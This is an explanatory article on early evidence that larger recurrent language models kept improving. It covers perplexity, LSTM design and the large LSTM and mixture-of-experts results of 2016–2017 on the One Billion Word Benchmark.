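# Early evidence that bigger recurrent language models keep improving, 2016–2017

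## How language models worked and were scored before 2016

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text, given the words before it. Speech recognisers and translation systems have long used such models to choose between candidate sentences that sound alike or mean nearly the same. Between February 2016 and December 2017, researchers at Google Brain (Google's deep-learning group) and the Chinese internet company Baidu published three studies of what happens when these models get larger or train on more text. Their language models were recurrent neural networks, the leading design before the transformer. The results are scores on a specific scale, mostly on one dataset, and can be judged only against earlier records.

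### Predicting the next word

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". *Blue*, *green* or *clear* could follow. *Refrigerator* almost certainly could not. A model that gets such judgments right at every position also gives a probability to whole sentences, because the chain rule of probability splits a text of k words into a product of next-word predictions:

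P(w₁ w₂ … wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₖ | w₁ … wₖ₋₁)

The bar means "given". The rule is exact, but the last factors are hard to estimate because most long contexts occur only once in any collection of text, so a model cannot look up what followed them last time.

For decades, language models usually ignored most of the context. An n-gram model uses only the last n−1 words and counts what followed them in the training text, so a 5-gram model uses the previous four words. Even sequences this short are often missing from the training text. *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (Chelba, Norouzi and Bengio, 2017) reports that on the Penn Treebank, a small standard corpus of about a million English words, 81% of the word pairs in the test text had appeared in the training text, but only 8.6% of the five-word sequences had. An n-gram model therefore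 needs smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen sequences and falls back on shorter ones. Kneser-Ney smoothing, which dates from 1995, was the standard choice, and a Kneser-Ney 5-gram model was the standard baseline for neural networks.

### Cross-entropy and perplexity

To score a model, researchers run it over text it has not trained on and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Call these probabilities p₁ to pₖ. The cross-entropy, or loss, is the average of their negative logarithms:

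H = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₖ) / k

With natural logarithms, the unit of loss is the nat. A word that the model gave a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats, and a word it gave a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.61 nats. A probability of zero would make the loss infinite, which is why smoothing is necessary.

Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale:

perplexity = e^H

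Perplexity is the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among. A model that assigned equal probability to every word in a vocabulary of 793,471 would have a perplexity of 793,471, which corresponds to a cross-entropy of 13.58 nats per word.

Differences in perplexity are easy to misread because perplexity is an exponential. The first of the three studies reported lowering the single-model record from 51.3 to 30.0. The natural logarithms of these figures are 3.94 and 3.40, so cross-entropy fell by 0.54 nats per word. That is a 42% cut in perplexity but only a 14% cut in cross-entropy. The typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct word rose from about 1.9% to 3.3%. Equal ratios of perplexity are equal steps in nats, so going from 60 to 50 is the same gain as going from 30 to 25. Ratios or nats are therefore better for judging whether improvement is slowing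 down, since raw differences in perplexity shrink even when progress is steady.

### What an LSTM does at each step

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a vector of numbers, its state, which can in principle hold information from any earlier point, whereas an n-gram model uses only a fixed window of words. Early recurrent networks were poor at this in practice because the error signal used in training shrank towards zero or grew uncontrollably as it passed back through many steps. The most successful remedy was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (Le, Jaitly and Hinton, 2015) describes its central part as a set of memory cells, each storing one number, with gates that control what enters each cell, what leaves it and how fast the stored value decays.

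The equations that Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014) set out in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* make this concrete. At each step the layer takes in two vectors, one for the current word and one for its own output at the previous step. It multiplies them by a matrix of learned weights and obtains four new vectors. Three are gates, squashed to lie between 0 and 1: the input gate i, the forget gate f and the output gate o. The fourth, g, holds candidate values to store, squashed to lie between −1 and 1. Then, element by element,

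new cell = f × old cell + i × g

output = o × tanh(new cell)

When the forget gate f is close to 1 and the input gate i is close to 0, the cell keeps its value from one word to the next, and the error signal passes back through it without shrinking. This lets a subject near the start of a sentence affect the model's prediction of the verb a dozen words later.

### Where the parameters sit

The parameters of such a model, the numbers that training adjusts, are in three parts. The embedding table, at the bottom, holds one vector for each word in the vocabulary. The recurrent core just described is in the middle. The output layer, or softmax layer, is at the top and also holds one vector per word. It takes the dot product of the core's output with each of its vectors to get a score for each word, then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities that add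 up to one.

With a vocabulary of 793,471 words and vectors of length 512, the embedding table has 793,471 × 512 ≈ 406 million weights, and the output layer has another 406 million. An LSTM layer with 512 units takes in 2 × 512 numbers and produces 4 × 512, so its matrix has 1,024 × 2,048 weights, or about 2.1 million. The embedding table and output layer together have nearly 400 times as many weights as the LSTM layer, which processes the context.

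*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) reports counts that agree with this arithmetic. Its LSTM with 512 units has 0.8 billion parameters in total, of which 2.4 million are core parameters (2.1 million in the LSTM itself and 0.3 million that resize its output). With four times as many units and word vectors of the same length, the core grows to 9.4 million, but the total still rounds to 0.8 billion. The total parameter count of such a model therefore mostly reflects the size of its vocabulary, and two models with nearly the same total can differ fourfold in the core parameters, which are the ones that matter for context.

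The two outer layers also need very different amounts of computation. Looking up an embedding means reading one row of a table, which takes almost no computation however long the table is. The output layer must score every word in the vocabulary to normalise the probabilities. Ji, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2015), in *BlackOut*, put the work of the output layer at V × h per word, for a vocabulary of V and a hidden layer of h units, against h² for the core of a simple recurrent network. With 1,024 units, that is over 800 million multiplications for the output layer and about one million for the core. Much of the research of those years looked for ways to reduce this work during training, such as scoring the correct word against a small random sample of wrong ones. Without such a method, training was very slow. Chen, Grangier and Auli (2015), in *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural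 Language Models*, trained each of their models for a week, and the one with a full output layer processed 156 million words in that time, less than a fifth of the training data.

### The One Billion Word Benchmark

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues introduced the One Billion Word Benchmark in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (2013). They started from English text, largely news, that the organisers of a 2011 translation workshop had put online. Removing duplicate sentences cut it from about 2.9 billion words to 829,250,940. They excluded words that occurred fewer than three times from the vocabulary, which left 793,471 entries. A single "unknown" token replaces every word outside the vocabulary, and such words make up 0.28% of the test text. They then put the sentences in random order, set aside 1% of them, and used one fiftieth of that portion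 as the test set, which contains 159,658 words.

The benchmark's sentences are in random order, which limits what it can measure. *No News is Good News* (Ngo, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) quotes one of them, "Well, Dexter caught up with me." The sentence before it comes from an unrelated article and does not help to predict *Dexter*. Ji and colleagues count about 30 million sentences in the corpus, which works out at about 27 words each, so a network seldom has more than a few dozen words of useful context. Earlier sentences do help in connected text such as the Penn Treebank, where Chelba and colleagues (2017) found that one LSTM's perplexity rose from 84 to 95 when they wiped its state at the start of each sentence. A larger network that made better use of whole paragraphs would not score any better for it on the billion-word set, whose builders said plainly that the set was no use for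 testing that ability.

The established alternative, the Penn Treebank, is roughly a thousand times smaller, with 929,000 training words and a vocabulary of 10,000. A network can memorise a training text of that size. Zaremba and colleagues found that, without countermeasures, their best LSTM on it had just 200 units in each of two layers and a test perplexity of 114.5. Larger networks overfitted, doing well on the training text but worse on new text. They improved on the small network only with dropout, a technique that randomly zeroes some of the network's signals during training. With it, perplexity fell to 82.7 at 650 units per layer and 78.4 at 1,500. Results on the Penn Treebank therefore depend largely on how well overfitting is prevented, and Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues gave this as their reason for using a larger dataset in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (2016).

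There was also evidence that findings from the small corpus did not carry over to larger ones. Chen and colleagues tried a faster output layer that first predicts a class of words and then a word within the class. Its perplexity was clearly worse than the full output layer's on the Penn Treebank (138.2 against 123.8) but much better on the billion-word set (85.2 against 108.3), because there it could train on far more text in the same week.

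### The records at the end of 2015

The best single model was published with the benchmark itself. Chelba and colleagues had trained a recurrent network of 1,024 units alongside a second component that used n-gram features, which record the short word sequences that have just occurred, going back nine words. The combined model scored 51.3 with 20 billion parameters, after ten days of training on 24 processors. The total also rounded to 20 billion when the network had 256 or 512 units, so most of the parameters must have belonged to the n-gram features.

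A model with no neural network came close behind. *Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (Shazeer, Pelemans and Chelba, 2014) extended n-gram counting to sequences with gaps in them and reported a score of 52.9. Recurrent networks without n-gram help did far worse than either model, and the best scores came from averaging the predictions of several models. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (Williams, Prasad and colleagues, 2015) reported one such average, using a network with 4,096 units.

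| Model | Source | Perplexity | Nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone, 512 units | Le and colleagues | 68.8 | 4.23 |
| Simple recurrent network alone, 2,048 units | Ji and colleagues | 68.3 | 4.22 |
| Kneser-Ney 5-gram | Chelba and colleagues | 67.6 | 4.21 |
| Skip-gram model, no neural network | Shazeer and colleagues | 52.9 | 3.97 |
| Recurrent network with n-gram features | Chelba and colleagues | 51.3 | 3.94 |
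| Recurrent network averaged with 5-gram | Williams and colleagues | 42.4 | 3.75 |
| Recurrent network averaged with 5-gram | Ji and colleagues | 42.0 | 3.74 |
| Average of many models | Shazeer and colleagues | 41.0 | 3.71 |

The comparison is a little rough because the two networks in the top rows predicted from a larger vocabulary of a million words, which is harder. But the difference in vocabulary can't explain so strong a pattern. Ji and colleagues retrained their network on the benchmark's own vocabulary and averaged it with a 5-gram model. Each model alone scored about 68, while the averaged model scored 47.3.

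Two equally good models can gain this much from averaging only if they fail on different words. An equal-weight average gives the correct word at least half the probability that the better model gave it, so its loss on that word is at most 0.69 nats higher than the better model's, and on some words it is far lower than the worse model's. Chen and colleagues examined where such failures occurred, using networks that were not recurrent and took a fixed window of ten words, but had the same kind of output layer. On a different news corpus, these networks matched or beat the Kneser-Ney model on frequent words, but most of them did worse than it on the rarest. An n-gram model can predict a rare name well if the phrase appeared in its training data, whereas a network needs many examples to learn how the name is used. The accepted view at the end of 2015 was therefore that recurrent networks were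 very good in combination with n-grams but worse on their own. Jozefowicz and colleagues summarised this view before setting out to overturn it.

It was unclear whether this reflected the nature of recurrent networks or how long they had been trained. Chen and colleagues found that most of the networks they stopped after a week were still improving, and concluded that training time, more than the amount of text, was the main limit on performance. Pairing a network with an n-gram model was also sometimes a way to save computation. Williams and colleagues had their network predict only the 64,000 most frequent words and used the 5-gram model for the rest.

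That group had asked whether recurrent language models would scale, and their results were encouraging but limited. Going from 128 units to 4,096, in five doublings, cut perplexity from 60.8 to 42.4. Each doubling lowered log perplexity by 0.06 to 0.08 nats, with the largest gain in the middle of the range and a smaller one at the end, while training time rose from six hours to two weeks. All of those scores came from combining the network with a 5-gram model, which partly obscures the network's own contribution. The two networks that Ji and colleagues tested alone suggest a larger gain per doubling, since going from 1,024 to 2,048 units cut perplexity from 78.4 to 68.3, or 0.14 nats. But two points are too few to establish a trend, and the better network still scored worse than a count-based n-gram model. It remained unclear whether a much larger network, trained for long enough and without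 n-grams, would keep improving, and by how much.

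## The large LSTMs of 2016 and what "bigger" meant in them

In February 2016 Jozefowicz and colleagues trained LSTMs of several sizes on the One Billion Word Benchmark without n-grams. Their best single network reached a perplexity of 30.0, down from the previous record of 51.3. It had 8,192 memory cells in each of two layers, compared with 1,024 units in the recurrent part of the previous record-holder, but only about a twentieth of that model's parameters. The new model was therefore bigger only if one counts recurrent units rather than parameters, and the claim that size produced the gain depends on the same choice.

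### Making a wide network affordable

An ordinary LSTM layer puts out as many numbers as it has memory cells, so widening the layer also enlarges every matrix that takes in its output. With 8,192 cells, the layer's own matrix would need 537 million weights, and an output layer for 793,471 words would need 6.5 billion. Jozefowicz and colleagues avoided this with a projection layer, a technique from speech recognition. An extra matrix compresses the layer's n outputs into a shorter vector of length p, and only the short vector goes on to the next step, the next layer and the output layer. The memory itself keeps all n cells. A name such as LSTM-2048-512 gives n and then p. If the word vectors also have length p, one layer has

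4n × 2p + n × p = 9np

weights, where the first product covers the gates and candidate values and the other covers the projection. With n = 8,192 and p = 1,024 this comes to 75.5 million, about a seventh of what the layer would need without projection. The output layer shrinks to 0.81 billion.

Scoring all 793,471 words at every position would still have taken up most of the training time. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, in which the network only has to pick the real next word out of a short list that also contains random "noise" words. Let p(w) be the probability that the network gives word w in the current context, and q(w) the known probability of drawing w as noise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that candidate i is the real word is

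[p(wᵢ) / q(wᵢ)] ÷ Σⱼ [p(wⱼ) / q(wⱼ)]

with the sum running over the list. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that common words turn up often among the noise. Training pushes this probability up for the real word, and the scores that the network learns in this way also give good probabilities over the full vocabulary.

Each training step covered 128 streams of text, 20 words at a time, for a total of 2,560 predictions. All of them shared the same 8,192 noise words, so the output layer needed about a hundredth of its usual computation. The saving applied only to training, because measuring perplexity still required scoring every word in the vocabulary. Importance sampling also gave lower perplexity than noise contrastive estimation, a closely related technique that classifies each candidate separately as real or noise. After one pass through the training text, an LSTM-2048-512 reached 60 with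 importance sampling and 97 with noise contrastive estimation. After fifty passes, the scores were 43.7 and 46.1.

In the best model, a small convolutional network replaced the table of input word vectors. It computed each word's vector from its spelling by sliding learned filters along the characters. The network had 72 million weights, compared with 820 million in the table, and perplexity improved slightly, from 30.6 to 30.0. The network could also handle words outside the vocabulary. For example, the nearest neighbour of the misspelling "incerdible" was "incredible".

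Training ran on 32 Tesla K40 GPUs, each processing different text and updating the shared weights without waiting for the others. An LSTM-2048-512 beat the old single-model record within two hours and reached a perplexity below 45 in under ten hours. The best model took about five days to reach 35, ten days to reach 32.5 and three weeks to reach its final score.

### What grew and what did not

The 2016 paper gave only total parameter counts. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* later listed core parameter counts for most of the same models, and those counts match the formula above. For the one-layer network with 8,192 units, the core count below comes from the formula, assuming its word vectors had length 2,048.

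| Model | Total parameters | Core parameters | Perplexity | Nats per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM-512-512 | 0.82 billion | 2.4 million | 54.1 | 3.99 |
| LSTM-1024-512 | 0.82 billion | 4.7 million | 48.2 | 3.88 |
| LSTM-2048-512 | 0.83 billion | 9.4 million | 43.7 | 3.78 |
| LSTM-8192-2048, no dropout | 3.3 billion | 151 million | 37.9 | 3.64 |
| LSTM-8192-2048, 50% dropout | 3.3 billion | 151 million | 32.2 | 3.47 |
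| Two layers, 8192-1024 | 1.8 billion | 151 million | 30.6 | 3.42 |
| The same with character inputs | 1.04 billion | 151 million | 30.0 | 3.40 |

The two word tables keep the total parameter count nearly constant across the three small LSTMs, yet perplexity drops by more than ten points. The core doubles from row to row, and the two doublings lower the loss by 0.115 and 0.098 nats. From the LSTM-2048-512 to the two-layer network, the core grows sixteenfold, or four more doublings, and the loss falls by another 0.36 nats, an average of 0.09 per doubling. The gains shrink slowly, and in hindsight one can fit a power law to them.

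Total parameters, which fell twentyfold from the old record, are a poor measure of size in this sense, because most of the old model's 20 billion parameters stored n-gram features, each used only when its particular word sequence appeared. Enlarging the recurrent part had helped in that model too. When Chelba and colleagues doubled it from 256 units to 512 and again to 1,024 in 2013, perplexity fell from 58.3 to 54.5 to 51.3. Log perplexity fell by 0.067 nats with the first doubling and 0.061 with the second.

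The two kinds of 8,192-unit network in the table have cores of equal size, because the two-layer version halves p to make room for its second layer. The one-layer version has nearly twice as many parameters in total but still scores worse, at 32.2 against 30.6.

The outer layers also matter, though. In one experiment, Jozefowicz and colleagues froze a trained LSTM and replaced its output table with a network that computed each word's output vector from its spelling. The total fell to 293 million weights, but perplexity rose to 39.8, which is 0.28 nats worse than the best model with the same core. This happened because words with similar spellings received similar vectors even when their meanings were unrelated. Adding a short learned correction for each word, which took about 100 million more weights, brought perplexity back down to 35.8. The weights in the output table can't explain the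 improvement across the small LSTMs, however, because their number stayed the same.

Averaging several networks is another way to make a model bigger. The ten best LSTMs together reached a perplexity of 26.1. Adding the Kneser-Ney 5-gram model lowered that only to 25.1, a gain of 0.04 nats. Ji and colleagues had gained far more by averaging their network with a 5-gram model a few months earlier. The record of 23.7 came from combining the ten LSTMs with the skip-gram model of 2014. Jozefowicz and colleagues concluded that n-grams were now of limited benefit. That is fair for the 5-gram model but understates the skip-gram model a little, since its gain of 0.10 nats is about as large as the gain from doubling the core. The skip-gram model also adds 33 billion parameters, so the record ensemble did not achieve the single model's reduction in parameters.

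The best LSTM also beat the 5-gram model at every level of word frequency, and by the widest margin on the rarest words. Chen and colleagues had found that most of their networks were weakest on such words.

### How much of the gain was size

The three small LSTMs give the cleanest evidence, because they differ only in the number of memory cells. Each has one layer, a projection to 512 numbers and 10% dropout. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* also describes a second run of the LSTM-2048-512, with a different optimiser and synchronised updates across 16 GPUs, which gives some idea of the noise. After ten passes through the data it scored 44.7, compared with 45.0 for the original. That difference is under 0.01 nats, while neighbouring sizes differ by about 0.1. It is therefore safe to credit the improvement over this fourfold range, from 2.4 to 9.4 million core parameters, to size.

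The sixteenfold jump to the largest models is harder to interpret because several other things changed with it, most importantly dropout. One 8,192-unit network scored 37.9 without dropout and 32.2 with it, a gain of 0.16 nats with no change in size. That is nearly half of the gap between the LSTM-2048-512 and the two-layer network. Dropout can't explain the whole gap, because even without it, the 8,192-unit network beat the LSTM-2048-512, which did use dropout, by 0.14 nats. The extra capacity seems to have helped on its own, and about twice as much once dropout kept the network from memorising the training text.

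The researchers were surprised that regularisation still helped on a dataset this large. They had chosen the benchmark because they believed overfitting was no longer the main limit on language models, but even an LSTM-2048-512 got worse on new text if they trained it long enough. The total parameter count, a measure of how much the model can memorise, helps explain this. The network has only 9.4 million core weights, but it has 0.83 billion weights in all, about one for every word of training text, and most of them belong to words that rarely occur. When the team cut the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words, the gap between training and test scores narrowed, and they suspected that rare words had too much capacity.

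The two networks also trained for different lengths of time. The smaller one, the LSTM-2048-512, reached its final score after about 50 passes through the data, and the larger two-layer network after about 100. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* also gives their scores after ten passes, which were 45.0 and 34.7 respectively. The gap at that point was 0.26 nats, compared with 0.36 at the end, so most of it was already there when the two networks had trained on the same amount of text. Further training improved the large network by another 0.13 nats and the small one by 0.03. The small network is unlikely to have caught up with more training, since it improved only from 44 to 43.7 between its twentieth and fiftieth passes.

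Equal text does not mean equal cost, however. Ten passes took the small network about eight hours on 32 GPUs and the large one 59 hours. (The 59 hours are hard to square with the five days that Jozefowicz and colleagues reported for reaching 35, though their figure is for the slightly slower version with character inputs.)

The extra layer probably contributed little by itself. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* compares several designs with 8.4 to 9.4 million core parameters, each trained for ten passes over the data. A stack of four LSTM layers with 512 units scored 46.0. Two other designs had an ordinary feed-forward block between two LSTM layers, and they scored 46.1 with a wide block and 45.7 with a deep one. The retrained LSTM-2048-512 scored 44.7, so the four results span only 0.03 nats. Nobody ran as careful a check at 151 million core parameters, but the one-layer and two-layer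 networks of that size differ by only 0.05 nats, and they also used different dropout rates.

Comparisons across papers are much weaker evidence about size. The 512-unit LSTM of Le and colleagues scored 68.8 in 2015, while the LSTM-512-512 scored 54.1 with the same number of memory cells. Le and colleagues' larger vocabulary explains some of the difference, but better training must explain much of the rest. The full fall from 51.3 to 30.0 therefore combines gains from size with gains from LSTMs, importance sampling, dropout and a great deal of hardware, and Jozefowicz and colleagues credited the combination.

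The series of sizes also stopped at a practical limit, because the best models were the largest that could fit into a GPU's memory. No plateau had appeared by then, but the next doubling was untested, and a plateau just beyond 151 million core parameters would have been consistent with every row of the table.

### Other networks at more than one size

Several other groups trained recurrent models of different sizes, and all found that larger ones did better. How much better depended on the data, the design and how they enlarged the network.

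Williams and colleagues doubled the number of units, which quadruples the core, so their gains per doubling are not directly comparable to those in the 2016 table. Their networks had no projection layer and a vocabulary of 64,000 words, and their published parameter counts fit 2 × 64,000 × n for the word tables plus n² for the core, where n is the number of units. Going from 128 units to 4,096 multiplied the total by 33, from 16.4 to 541 million, and the core by 1,024. Each doubling of units improved the score by 0.06 to 0.08 nats. Per doubling of the core, the gain is only 0.03 to 0.04, well below the 0.09 to 0.115 that Jozefowicz and colleagues obtained. The scores of Williams and colleagues also include help from a 5-gram model, and their networks were simple recurrent networks, which Jozefowicz and colleagues found to be about five points worse than LSTMs of similar size.

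The same group also trained networks on a billion words of their own corpus and tested them on transcripts of TED talks. Log perplexity fell in a nearly straight line as they enlarged the network, and at 8,192 units perplexity reached 57.5, 48% lower than the 5-gram model's. When they varied the amount of training text, a 2,048-unit network gained little from more text beyond about 4 billion words, and they proposed using a larger network to fix this.

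The results in *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hwang and Sung, 2016) fit that account well. The models predict one character at a time, so they have no large word tables and their total parameter count is close to the core count. Their per-character scores can be converted to per-word perplexity. On 37 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*, the perplexity of a plain four-layer LSTM fell from 93.3 to 82.4 when its layers were widened from 512 to 1,024 units. This quadrupled the parameters, from 7.4 to 29.5 million, and lowered the loss by 0.12 nats per word.

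Hwang and Sung's own design adds a slower module that updates once per word. The same widening lowered this model's loss by 0.06 nats on the *Wall Street Journal* text (perplexity fell from 73.6 to 69.2) and by 0.32 nats on the One Billion Word Benchmark (from 83.3 to 60.7). An almost identical increase in size therefore produced about five times the improvement on a corpus more than twenty times as large. Hwang and Sung used no dropout or other regularisation, so overfitting may have held back the wider network on the smaller corpus. They expected still larger networks to improve further on the benchmark, but each run took weeks and they trained only two.

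Their *Wall Street Journal* results also show that a change of design could help more than an increase in size. The smaller hierarchical model, with 8.5 million parameters, scored 73.6 and easily beat the plain LSTM with 29.5 million.

Adding layers consistently improved results on the benchmark. In 2017 Chelba and colleagues added a second layer to an LSTM with one layer of 2,048 units. This doubled the size of the core and reduced perplexity from 48 to 43, a drop of 0.11 nats, which is similar to the gains from doubling the small LSTMs of 2016.

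A comparison at equal training time provides the least favourable evidence for size. In *Factorization Tricks for LSTM Networks*, Kuchaiev and Ginsburg (2017) retrained the two-layer 8192-1024 network for a week on four newer V100 GPUs, along with versions that had fewer core weights. One version replaced each layer's large matrix with the product of two thin ones. Another split each layer into two groups that ran independently.

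| Model | Core parameters | Words per second | Perplexity after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 151 million | 33,800 | 35.1 |
| Two groups | 84 million | 41,700 | 36.0 |
| Thin matrices | 52 million | 56,500 | 36.3 |

Removing almost two thirds of the core raised the loss by only 0.03 nats, whereas the trend in the 2016 table would have predicted an increase of about 0.14. The thinned network kept all 8,192 memory cells in each layer and processed two thirds more text in the week. Kuchaiev and Ginsburg stressed that the full network had a lower training loss after the same number of steps. With fixed hardware and time, though, that advantage had to make up for the large core's slower training, and after one week it had barely done so. They also tried four and eight groups, which scored 40.6 and 39.4. Those two results deserve less weight because the number of steps listed for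 each is far below what its listed speed would give over a full week.

### Similar scores on less hardware

Three weeks on 32 GPUs was beyond most research groups, but within a year researchers at Facebook came close to the 2016 scores with much less GPU time. In *Efficient softmax approximation for GPUs*, Grave, Joulin and colleagues (2016) reduced the computation in the output layer by using the fact that a few words make up most of any text. In the Penn Treebank, a fifth of the vocabulary covers 87% of the words. Their "adaptive softmax" keeps the most frequent words in a short list that the network scores every time. It groups the rest into a few clusters and scores the words in a cluster only when needed. Rare words also get shorter vectors, since there are too few examples to learn much about them. Unlike importance sampling, this reduces the computation needed to run the model as well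 as to train it.

With this output layer, an LSTM with 2,048 units reached 43.9 after five passes through the data, in less than three days on a single GPU. The LSTM-2048-512 took 34 hours on 32 GPUs to reach 43.7, which is about fifteen times as many GPU-hours, though on older chips. The two networks have the same number of units, but their cores differ in size. The Facebook network is a standard LSTM with word vectors of length 256 and no projection, which gives it a core of about 19 million weights, twice that of the LSTM-2048-512. With a second layer, Grave and colleagues reached 39.8, a gain of 0.10 nats.

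Soon afterwards another Facebook team, which shared one member with the first, dropped recurrence. In *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks*, Dauphin, Fan and colleagues (2016) built a network in which each layer looks at a short, fixed stretch of preceding positions, so that a stack of layers covers a longer but still limited context. Each layer computes two vectors from its inputs and uses one to gate the other, much like an LSTM's output gate. Within a layer, the computation at one position doesn't depend on the result at the previous one, so the network can process all the words of a training sentence at once. On one GPU, with the same adaptive output layer, it reached a perplexity of 38.1, against 39.8 for the two-layer LSTM. A larger version reached 31.9 after two weeks on eight GPUs. This was 0.04 nats worse than the large LSTM's 30.6, but used a sixth of the GPU-weeks,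 again on newer chips. Dauphin and colleagues reported as a rule of thumb that larger models of their design did better too.

Their list of results on the benchmark also includes a score of 23.3 for a grouped LSTM by Kuchaiev and Ginsburg, which would have beaten every other single model of the time by a wide margin. It should not count as a record, because it came from an early version of the paper that contained errors. In the corrected version, Kuchaiev and Ginsburg thank two colleagues for helping to find the errors and report 40.6 for a network of the same kind after a week of training.

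A fixed window could do so well partly because the benchmark's sentences are shuffled. Chelba and colleagues tested this in 2017 by limiting an LSTM to the previous twelve words. With one layer it scored 49, the same as an LSTM with unlimited context. With two layers it scored 46, against 43 with unlimited context, so the larger network did make some use of words further back. Still, most of the large LSTMs' gains in 2016 must have come from better use of the nearest dozen or two words. The convolutional design also did well on text with longer contexts. On WikiText-103, a corpus of whole Wikipedia articles, it scored 44.9 on one GPU, against 48.7 for an LSTM with 1,024 units.

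In all these networks, including those with an adaptive output layer or a convolutional design, each core weight is used in one multiplication per word. Operations per timestep in the LSTMs of 2016 therefore grew from 2.4 million to 151 million in exact proportion to their core parameters, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the benefit came from storing more and how much from computing more.

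## More parameters without more computation: sparsely gated mixtures of experts

In the LSTMs of 2016, storage and computation could only grow together. A model with ten times the parameters needed ten times the computation per word, and training it on ten times the text as well would take a hundred times the computation in total. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2016 study of large LSTMs, and six colleagues published a way to avoid this in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They built a layer out of many small networks, called experts, and ran only four of them for each word. This let them go from 4 experts to 131,072 with almost the same computation per word. Their experiments also show how much extra parameters help by themselves.

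Mixtures of experts date from 1991, and several groups had already proposed conditional computation, in which only some parts of a network run for each input. But GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and earlier work had used image datasets of at most 600,000 pictures. Shazeer's team doubted that so few labels could properly train even millions of parameters, let alone billions. Text was better suited to the method because there is so much of it.

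### One word's path through the layer

The model has two LSTM layers of 512 units with the mixture of experts between them. At each position in the text, the first LSTM puts out a vector x of 512 numbers. The mixture turns x into another vector of 512 numbers, y, which goes on to the second LSTM:

y = G(x)₁ E₁(x) + G(x)₂ E₂(x) + … + G(x)ₙ Eₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is its gate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much that output counts. Each expert is an ordinary feed-forward network with about a million weights and one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The model saves computation by not running experts whose gates are zero.

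A small gating network computes the gates. It multiplies x by a learned matrix to get one score per expert, then adds random noise to each score. The size of the noise depends on x through a second learned matrix. The network keeps the k highest scores, sets the rest to minus infinity and applies a softmax, so the gates for the k chosen experts add up to one and the others are exactly zero. This method is called noisy top-k gating.

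Consider a layer with four experts, k = 2, and scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 before noise. Without noise, the layer selects the first two experts. The exponentials of their scores are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, so the gates are 0.73, 0.27, 0 and 0. The layer's output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x), and experts 3 and 4 are not computed. With noise, expert 3 would sometimes score higher than expert 2 and be selected instead.

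Ordinary backpropagation trains the gating network along with the rest of the model. With at least two experts active, a small change in either surviving score shifts weight from one expert to the other and changes the loss, so the gating network receives a gradient. The gating function is still discontinuous in places. If expert 3's score rose just past 1.0, its gate would jump from 0 to about 0.27. Shazeer's team called these discontinuities "theoretically scary" but had not seen them cause problems in practice.

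Scoring thousands of experts takes a lot of computation. A single gating network for 131,072 experts would need 67 million multiplications per word just for the noiseless scores, eight times the computation in the rest of the model, excluding the output layer. The larger models therefore choose experts in two stages. A first gating network picks two groups, and a second network in each chosen group picks two experts, so four still run. The largest model had 256 groups of 512 experts.

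The experts came to specialise. In a version of the model for translation, one expert handled the word "a" when it introduced the object of a verb in phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a central" and "taken a leading".

It is less clear how much this learned division of labour matters. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with a fixed rule in transformers, the design that succeeded recurrent networks. The rule assigned every word in the vocabulary to one of 64 experts in advance, balancing the assignment only by word frequency. On Reddit discussions, this gave a perplexity of 23.2, against 23.7 for a learned gate and 25.0 for a network without experts. Learned gating did better in a variant with 16 experts in each of five layers. Assigning experts by position in the sequence gave 25.1, no better than having no experts.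 So the choice of expert has to depend on the text, but a simple rule can provide most of the benefit.

### Why a few experts take over

Unless training corrects for it, the gating network tends to send nearly every word to the same few experts. An expert that starts out slightly better receives more words, so it trains faster, scores higher and receives even more. The other experts never catch up, and the model hardly uses their parameters.

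The team's remedy was to add two penalties to the training loss. The first concerns an expert's importance, the sum of its gates over a batch of text. The penalty is

w × (standard deviation of the importance values ÷ their mean)²

where w is a weight that the researchers set by hand. Without the weight, it is zero when all experts matter equally. If every word in a batch produced the gates in the example above, it would be about 1.4.

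Experts with equal importance can still process different numbers of words, because one may get a few words with large gates and another many words with small ones. When the experts are on different GPUs, the expert with the most words can run out of memory and delay the others. The second penalty therefore has the same form as the first but uses load, the number of words an expert processes.

A count has no gradient, so the researchers replaced it with the probability that the expert would make the top k if only its own noise were drawn again. Suppose that in the example the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the current draws are all zero. Expert 3 scores 0.5 and has to beat 1.0, which has a probability of 0.31. For experts 1, 2 and 4 the probabilities are 0.93, 0.69 and 0.02. The main purpose of the noise is to make these probabilities change smoothly with the scores, so that training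 can adjust them.

In a model with 256 experts, trained for ten passes through the One Billion Word Benchmark, using either penalty or both lowered perplexity from 39.8 to 35.6 or 35.7, an improvement of 0.11 nats. Penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 gave practically the same score.

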